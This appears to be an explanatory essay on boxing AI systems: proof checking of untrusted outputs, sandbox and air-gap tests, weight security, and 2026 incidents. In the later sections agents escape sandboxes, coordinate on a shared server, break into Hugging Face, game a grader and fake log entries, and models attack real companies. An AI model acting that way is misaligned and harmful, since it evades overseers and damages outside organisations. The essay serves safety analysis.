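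Premise 3 is true of many inventions, but people can know that an answer is right without knowing how anyone found it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and see that the answer is correct, no matter who supplied the numbers or why.

So the argument depends mainly on premise 4. If people can reliably check some superhuman outputs, a sealed AI that produces only those may be both useful and fairly safe.

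### A proof from an untrusted author

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic, usually by computer because there are so many steps. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, a small program called the kernel does the checking. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, mentions that a checker for another proof language is only 350 lines long.

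Suppose people want a theorem proved by a sealed AI that may be hostile. They could proceed as follows:

1. They write the theorem in Lean themselves and keep their copy outside the container.
2. The AI writes a proof.
3. A separate computer, also offline, converts the proof into a data file that lists the logical steps and contains nothing to run.
4. Several checking programs confirm that the file proves the theorem people wrote, and that every step follows the rules.
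5. People learn whether the checkers accepted the proof, and delete the file.

Mathematicians did much of this in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Maier wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

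A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same data file. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was the one already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and several checkers had accepted the proof's steps. The checkers read only the inert file, so malicious code in the original could not reach them.

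None of these checks relied on Claude's honesty, so they would work just as well for a proof from a sealed AI. Premise 4 is therefore false as a claim about all superhuman outputs. Mathematicians had failed to solve this problem for more than 160 years, and people can be sure the proof is right without understanding it.

The procedure also leaves a hostile AI very little influence. The scientist who asks Yampolskiy's AI which cure to try first gets a one-bit answer, which may be a lie. This procedure also returns one bit, but if the checkers work, an answer of "accepted" must be true, so the AI can only withhold a proof. As with Yampolskiy's questions, people should pick theorems for which any pattern of successes and failures is harmless.

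### How much computers can now check

The Riemann proof is one of several very large proofs from 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues formalized a result whose first proof fills thousands of journal pages, and found an issue in one of the published arguments.

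The method has also spread to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs reuse. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

| What the AI proved | Lines of proof | What people still have to check |
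|---|---:|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | One short statement |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | A definition that experts had already vetted |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Security properties of 123 libraries | 180 million | The properties, the permitted inputs and a model of the computer |

The length of a proof hardly matters to the people who rely on it, because computers check it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the whole Riemann proof in under 28 minutes. The work left for people depends on how long and unfamiliar the theorem's statement is.

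### What an accepted proof leaves open

A checker cannot verify that people wrote down the theorem they meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. A natural way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

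Buzzard's mistake makes the statement false, so no proof of it would pass. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was the intended one. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. Buzzard also counted 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code might have assumed so.

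The checkers may have bugs as well. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past one. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and people found a short spike of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. In response, he created con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to, but a hostile superintelligence might well try. It would need to fool several independently written checkers at once.

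People who distrust an AI would also have to avoid using it to check its own work. Sutherland checked the Riemann proof with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model had helped write the proof. This did little harm because dozens of other people were compiling the same code, but it would be bad practice with a system that might be hostile.

Step 5 of the procedure, in which people delete the file, creates a further difficulty. Mathematicians want to know *why* a theorem is true, and the Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to work explaining the new ideas in Alpöge's proof. Somebody has to read the proof to find those ideas. If the file's lines average 40 characters, it holds over five billion bits, compared with one bit in the checkers' verdict. Reading it reopens the channel that the procedure closed, although a reader looking for mathematical ideas need not act on anything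 else in the text.

Even critics who accept the argument about proofs can say that a sealed prover is of little use, because curing a disease takes more than proving a given theorem. In many fields, the hard part is working out which theorem would help. If the AI also suggests the theorems, people are again following its advice.

### Software and medicines

Verified software is useful outside mathematics, but existing proofs cover only part of what people want from a program. Claude's proofs concern 239 entry points, where test programs feed data into the libraries. They show that the programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

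This is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. But a program that never crashes may still do something its users would hate. For example, an email program could forward every message to a stranger and still satisfy the no-crash property.

To rule out hidden effects, people have to specify everything the program may do. This is easy for a sorting program, which must return the same items it was given, in order, and do nothing else. Nobody has a comparable specification of what a hospital's records system should do in every circumstance. The post *provably safe ai* raises this objection to Tegmark's programme, whose examples include proving that a plane will not fly into buildings. Somebody has to turn that requirement into mathematics, and if an AI does it, people need some reason to trust that AI.

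A drug design is even harder to check. Chemists can make the molecule and confirm its structure, but no program can prove what it will do in a human body. A proof about a mathematical model of the body would not cover anything the model leaves out. Research on "guaranteed-safe" systems, as Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* calls them, faces the same limit because its guarantees are relative to a model of the world.

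People would therefore have to rely on trials. If 3,000 volunteers take the drug and none suffers a serious side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. A rate just under that would still harm nearly 10,000 of every ten million patients. The calculation also assumes that any harm shows up during the trial. That is often reasonable for a drug that people designed in good faith, but much less so for one designed by an AI that knows how long trials last and could delay the harm until afterward.

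Premise 4 is therefore wrong about proofs, partly right about large software, and close to right about medicines from a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly choose examples, such as curing cancer, where checking is weakest.

### Sealing as a first line of defence

Some writers think this leaves enough room for a sealed AI to do important work. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* responds to a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that people cannot use an AI with bad aims to stop others from building dangerous ones. The post suggests that a boxed AI might safely solve mathematically specified problems through interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a prover in a way that almost certainly exposes a false claim. One such problem might be designing the next container. *Shallow Review* describes plans for a gatekeeper program that lets an AI's actions through only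 if they are provably safe.

Sealing an AI can help even when people can't fully check its output. Yudkowsky and Soares write that once people let an AI affect the world in order to use it, "you lose the safety in the process", but people lose only some of the safety. An AI with an internet connection might do damage within minutes, while a sealed one that designs drugs has to wait for chemists, factories and trials, which gives people time to notice that something is wrong. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reached a similar judgment about an AI that only answers questions.

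Sealing an AI also does not make it less useful when its task needs no connection. A system that writes proofs, for example, does not need email. An owner could accept proofs freely, accept software only after verification, and refuse any design that nobody can test safely. This policy requires an owner who is willing to turn down valuable outputs, but it does not require a perfect barrier or a general way to check outputs.

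### The pressure to connect

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such owners exist. They call the idea of laboratories keeping advanced AI in a box "rather quaint", since the companies are making every effort to connect their systems to the internet. Companies let AIs choose what code to run, and smaller firms attach each new model to every tool they can find. An AI that can read a customer's email and browse the web earns more than one that can't. They add that a company that held back would lose out to a more reckless competitor.

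Selling an AI to the public connects it to the outside world through its users. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI can get outside help by paying, tricking or asking its users. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model known for flattering people, many users demanded its return, even though the model had not been trying to recruit supporters.

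These examples show that developers connect the products they sell. They are weaker evidence about the most dangerous models, because a company can sell one system and keep another sealed. They also do not show how much revenue a company would lose by sealing a particular model, so they cannot establish how strong a law or a customer's demand would have to be to outweigh that loss. They are not evidence about how well a seal works while it is in place.

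Even if an AI's outputs can be checked, companies will still face pressure to connect it, because many services customers pay for, such as booking a flight or answering today's email, require a connection however trustworthy the AI is. Sealing the AI only during training and testing conflicts less with business, because it delays the connected product without ruling it out. But offline tests lose some realism, and a company in a close race may not accept even a few weeks' delay.

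## What tests show about AI hacking ability

A company that isolates its models only during training and testing will probably use a software sandbox. Whether the sandbox holds depends on how good the model inside is at finding flaws, so an unchanged sandbox may contain one model but not its successor. In 2026, several organisations measured how good models had become at hacking.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

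The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must attack without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the range, called The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

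This was a fairly easy target. AISI had deliberately left a way in, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. This time, AISI did not deliberately include a way to break in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SpecterOps, a security company, helped build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. AISI told the models only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research division's computers.

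AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Reported |
|---|---|---:|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | April |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April |
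| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December |

Ten runs are too few for fine comparisons, and the rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The December result is much firmer, because if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

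The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to last "a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects to coverage that contrasted the five hours with the five months, because this compares passing a test with building one and doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

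AISI also noted that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Models that work this way may find weaknesses nobody knew about, so it is risky to rely on a barrier just because it has no known weaknesses.

### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also gives models shorter hacking tasks, and measures the length of each task by the time a human expert needs to do it. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, the length would grow about 2.8 times at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second.

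Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each at least eight hours long, on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure its limit. The research organisation Epoch AI used a different index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead (*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*).

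These estimates rest on few long tasks and few models, and AISI does not treat the curve as a forecast. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, so the results understate what models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap. Despite these limits, the estimates suggest that sandbox tests go out of date quickly, because a sandbox that held the best model in January may face a far stronger one by December.

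### The conditions that favoured the models

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse to help with hacking. The results therefore do not show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who want broader access. But someone designing a container should probably assume that the safeguards are off, because the container is meant for cases where the model's training has failed to restrain it.

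The lack of defenders matters more. Automated protection ran on Zero Energy's computers, but no person or AI was watching the network and responding. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted most of a day, which would have given an alert team time to cut it off. The test therefore can't show how the models would have handled the automatic shutdowns that Babcock and colleagues recommended, or whether they could have avoided detection.

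The models also started with more access than AISI had intended, because of a mistake in the network setup. They had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that they were effectively in the position of an intruder who already has a foothold. AISI plans to test starting with and without a foothold separately in the next version. The mistake makes the result weaker evidence about whether outsiders could break into a company. It matters less for whether a model could break out of a sandbox, since that model already runs on the developer's own machines, though a good sandbox would give it less access than the test did.

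The models also had some smaller advantages. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections that worked poorly in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

The lack of internet access and human help also held the models back. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks that a bigger budget or better supporting software could improve them.

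Tests on real products gave a more mixed picture. The security company Irregular set models to work on real software and hardware, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the hard challenges, and neither model solved any in the top category. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels imperfectly predict which challenges a model can solve. A well-made barrier may be closer in difficulty to the "elite" challenges than to a company network, but Irregular did not test one.

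### Can an ordinary virtual machine hold a model?

The conclusion about virtual machines that Schneier quoted in September came from *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), which Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, published on 26 August. Fame Systems' *Sandboxing Test* (2026) identifies him as the source. OpenAI had given Trail of Bits early access to GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, and Dinaburg told the model to escape the kind of virtual machine he normally used as a sandbox.

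Dinaburg counted three break-outs. In the first, the agent crashed the computer about an hour after starting and did not get out, but Dinaburg was sure it would have with a little more work. He then installed the updates available for his system, and the agent broke out using already known flaws that the updates had not fixed. After he rebuilt parts of the software from the newest versions, the agent broke out again, this time with the help of flaws that nobody had reported.

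Quick updates would have prevented the second break-out but not the third. Dinaburg next tried Firecracker, a virtual machine designed for security and stripped of most features. The agent crashed the computer again but did not break out. Dinaburg thought the agent might have succeeded with more time, so this one test is hopeful but doesn't establish that Firecracker is safe.

The agent ran outside the virtual machine and operated inside it remotely, because Dinaburg expected crashes. It was not isolated from the internet, and it fetched code and research papers as it worked. A reader of Schneier's blog, MW, doubted that it would have had much success without that outside research. Nobody has published a comparison of the agent's results with and without internet access, but MW's point is a reason to combine barriers, since a sandbox without internet access might be harder to leave when the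 model has less information about it.

Keeping information from a model is difficult, however. In April, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute and one of its operators by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, according to AISI's list of publications.

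Other readers of Schneier's post blamed the choice of tool, and one, iAPX, recommended a separate computer with few or no connections. Dinaburg advised giving agents as little access as possible, watching them, limiting their time and starting each job in a clean environment. All of this supports the weak claim for software sandboxes, but it gives little support to the strong claim because the outcome depended so much on which virtual machine he used.

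### No test of an air gap

None of these tests put a model behind an air gap. AISI turned off internet access during the Zero Energy runs, but the model was connected to the network it was attacking and was never asked to reach a computer it had no connection to. The ability to find software flaws is of little use for reaching such a computer unless something else links it to the model's machine.

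Jared Atkinson, SpecterOps's chief technology officer, told Assured Intelligence (2026) that what matters is whether an attacker can eventually reach a system, not whether the system is directly online. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached computers that had no internet connection. Atkinson was talking about human intruders, and he recommended monitoring isolated networks more closely than others. A model's hacking skill could matter once somebody carries its files across an air gap, but the published tests don't show how often the model would succeed.

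A simulated network also differs from an AI developer's own network. A real AI company may have a security team on duty around the clock, which would make a break-out harder. It also has thousands of machines, tools that staff built in a hurry, and researchers who need exceptions to the rules, all of which could make one easier. Organisations can easily overlook weaknesses in their own systems. AISI reports that in July, after its staff spent two weeks using several models to search a test version of their research platform, they found a previously unknown fault that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. They fixed it. Developers can use models in the same way to find and fix faults in a container before they put a model inside.

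The tests also measure what a model can do when told to attack, rather than what it would do unprompted. There is some evidence about unprompted behavior. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and in 10 of 122 runs of one test in July, an agent acted on the live internet without permission (Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

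### Stealing the model

A barrier also has to keep outsiders from taking the model. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it elsewhere without its developer's monitoring or restrictions. The result is the same as a full escape, even if the model did nothing to cause it.

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would need the model's design as well as its weights, but the design is harder to keep secret. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly.

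Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, says it identified 38 distinct ways of attacking. RAND grouped attackers by their resources and proposed five security levels (SLs) to match:

| Level | Attackers it should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
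| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's highest security level includes completely isolated networks. SecurityWeek reported in June 2024 that these were among the measures RAND thought might take five years to put in place. RAND also judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. On that view, a company has to isolate a model to protect it from a determined state.

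But RAND also assumed that most commercial models must be available online, which limits how far their owners can isolate them. As a partial solution, it suggested keeping the weights behind an interface that makes copying difficult, since customers need only the model's answers. The size of the weights file also helps, but only if the company limits how fast data can leave. Over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, a one-terabyte model could be copied in a little over two hours. Limiting the connection doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, so an air gap also needs guards and searches.

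RAND's work has since led to a more detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026), which is a first attempt to set out what a data centre would need to reach the top level. Its stated aim is only that such a centre "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers.

The attackers may also have changed. In 2024, RAND sorted them by the people, money and expertise they could draw on. If a group can now run a skilled AI hacker for a few hundred dollars, it may do what only a better-funded group could do before, and a defence built for SL3 may stop fewer of the attackers it was meant for. Developers restrict access to their best hacking models, which should slow the spread of this ability. However, AISI found that leading open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released only four to seven months earlier. AISI warned that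 this gap may not hold for more recent jumps in ability.

Protecting the weights does not protect the knowledge needed to build a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the methods and know-how behind advanced systems, and identifies 44 ways to attack them. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and RAND notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. A company could therefore isolate its own model completely while leaks of its methods still help a competitor build a model without that isolation.

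## The 2026 break-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI disclosed the break-out on 21 July, and nine days later Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. OpenAI's agents had defeated a software barrier, whereas Anthropic's models had used an internet connection that people had left open by mistake.

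The fullest accounts of the OpenAI case, both published on 26 August, are a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the METR report with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could cover and could remove unpublished information from their text.

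### What the agents were allowed to reach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. But agents often need to install standard software, so OpenAI let them contact a package server, an internal service that fetches software from the internet and passes on copies. This indirect connection meant there was no air gap between the agents and the internet. Some other research jobs could also fetch web pages through a controlled cache, but OpenAI identifies the package server as the main way out in the Hugging Face case.

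### The warning signs, April to early July

Agents first wrote a file of their own to the package server on 20 April. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. It couldn't open them, so it tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. Four days later, another agent was missing a different file and left a note on the server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and started leaving their own, using the server as a message board.

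The agents could do this without exploiting any flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login. Lampson would have called the server a storage channel. Babcock and colleagues had wanted containers to stop one test from affecting another, and OpenAI's sandbox stopped doing so about two weeks before any agent is known to have reached the internet through the package server.

That happened on 26 May, partly through information from the board. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. Six weeks later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

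On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff investigated and traced the activity to the evaluation, and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents then generated so much traffic that the server crashed late on 4 July. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had created an unauthorised account and installed their own programs. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' logins and set up a rebuilt server that had no shared login and blocked the known weak points. They also reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

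These repairs dealt with the flaw the staff had found. But the agents could still contact a server with internet access, and many still had tasks they could not solve.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Agents got back on the internet through another previously unknown weakness just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. By that evening they had a new message board.

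On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then reached the internet through the package server, which was an exception to the rule against outside connections.

Several agents guessed that Hugging Face might store material related to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server, and in under 13 hours they gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also used an account at another company to store credentials and files, and took over a test application that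 a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

The models stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, so this was a break-out and not a full escape. That mattered on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process shut them down. The attack faded, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

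Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet know that the intruder was its own AI, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected any of OpenAI's data.

By 19 July, agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's research systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator rights. (Babcock and colleagues had also asked for resets that remove everything an AI leaves behind.) An alarm went off just after noon, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.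 OpenAI told the public the next day, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model that had done most of the hacking.

OpenAI's staff had therefore first seen forbidden internet access more than six weeks before agents ran code at Hugging Face. The company then took another nine days to connect the breach with its own agents. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

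### How many agents took part, and what they wanted

METR counted roughly 700 agents in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier belief that there were one or two. The smaller number may come from confusing agents with models. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal research model, but a developer can run one model as thousands of agents at once. OpenAI describes each model's role but does not say how many agents there were.

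Larger numbers are also correct, but they count different things. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these runs, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's figures cover only 7 to 13 July, so they leave out the agents that used the server in May and June and those that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

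The two accounts also differ on motive. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR found that most of them were more interested in how OpenAI would mark the test. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper, and believed that an automated marker would check the record of their work and reject any flag they had not earned. They hoped to find details of how this marker worked at Hugging Face. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have handed in the flags they had calculated.

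The tasks gave agents a reason to cheat. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30–40% of all the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. Both figures could be right if models had solved some tasks in unintended ways.

Agents feared the imaginary marker, so they also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small experiments. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see, unless those logs differ from the transcripts it gave METR. Either way, agents were trying out the kind of tampering that makes a container's test results untrustworthy.

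METR's findings rely partly on a model that took part in the attack. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do much of the reading. They could not rule out that it misled them. They checked what they could by hand and found several mistakes, but no deliberate deception.

### What an air gap would have changed

The OpenAI case supports the weak claim, that isolation alone is not enough, but only for software sandboxes. It does not show that physical separation fails, because nothing was physically separated.

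If OpenAI had loaded the package server from a disk and connected neither the server nor the sandboxes to any outside network, the agents could still have taken over the server and used it to exchange messages. However skilled they were, they could not have reached Hugging Face without persuading or tricking someone into carrying something out for them. Agents would have had to wait whenever they needed software that was not on the disk.

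An air gap would have protected OpenAI's own systems less. On 19 July, agents moved from the package server into other parts of the research environment. If those parts had been on the same side of the gap as the agents, the agents could have attacked them just as easily. A company would need further barriers inside the isolated network to prevent this.

The slow response was a separate failure. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by itself, since the agents responsible came from runs that OpenAI launched after the repairs. OpenAI would also have had to keep its hacking evaluations paused until it understood what the agents had been doing on the board. It could have done so on 5 and 6 July, when the evaluations were already at a standstill and staff were examining the damage.

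OpenAI has since changed its sandboxes and monitoring, and says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the June alarm went off two weeks before the breach, and the people who responded to it decided to let the run continue.

### Mythos Preview and the requested break-out

Anthropic had described a smaller break-out in April, in the document it published with Claude Mythos Preview. A simulated user had told an early version of the model to try to escape a secured sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandbox was meant to allow access to only a few approved online services, but the model got around this limit and gained broad access to the internet. The researcher learnt of its success from an unexpected email.

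Software restrictions failed here too, but the model was following instructions, so its success is evidence of its ability and only weak evidence of what it would do unasked. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, apparently to show that it had succeeded. Nobody had asked it to do this, so the posts are better evidence of how it acts unprompted. Anthropic points out that the sandbox was separate from the computers that held the model's weights and that the model did not show it could reach them, so the incident was far from a full escape.

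The same document also covers attempts that nobody requested. During training, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It was trying to download data that would let it take a shortcut. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only for its task. At a 0.01% success rate, a developer that runs ten million episodes should expect about a thousand successful break-outs.

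Roughly one in five episodes with an attempt ended in success, so those sandboxes worked in most of them. An outside tester also gave Mythos Preview a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software, and the model found no new way out. Both results count against the strong claim that isolation makes little difference, at least for that model in the spring of 2026.

### Anthropic's evaluations with live internet access

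The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had broken into real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

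All four incidents happened in tests built by the security company Irregular. In each test, Claude was given a fictional target and a flag to find, and was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a set-up mistake that neither company had noticed. None of the instructions said which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
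|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Argued itself back into believing it was in a simulation |
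| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address. It tried to find money for a phone number, then found an email provider that did not require one. Early on it wrote that if the internet were real, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It later decided that the internet was fake, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get into a database.

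The Center for AI Safety counts these cases as escapes alongside OpenAI's. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models did not need to hack their way out. No barrier was in place to keep them offline, and they hacked other people's systems once they were online. AISI's July test, in which an agent acted on the live internet without permission, differed in that the institute had deliberately given the model, Mythos 5, internet access.

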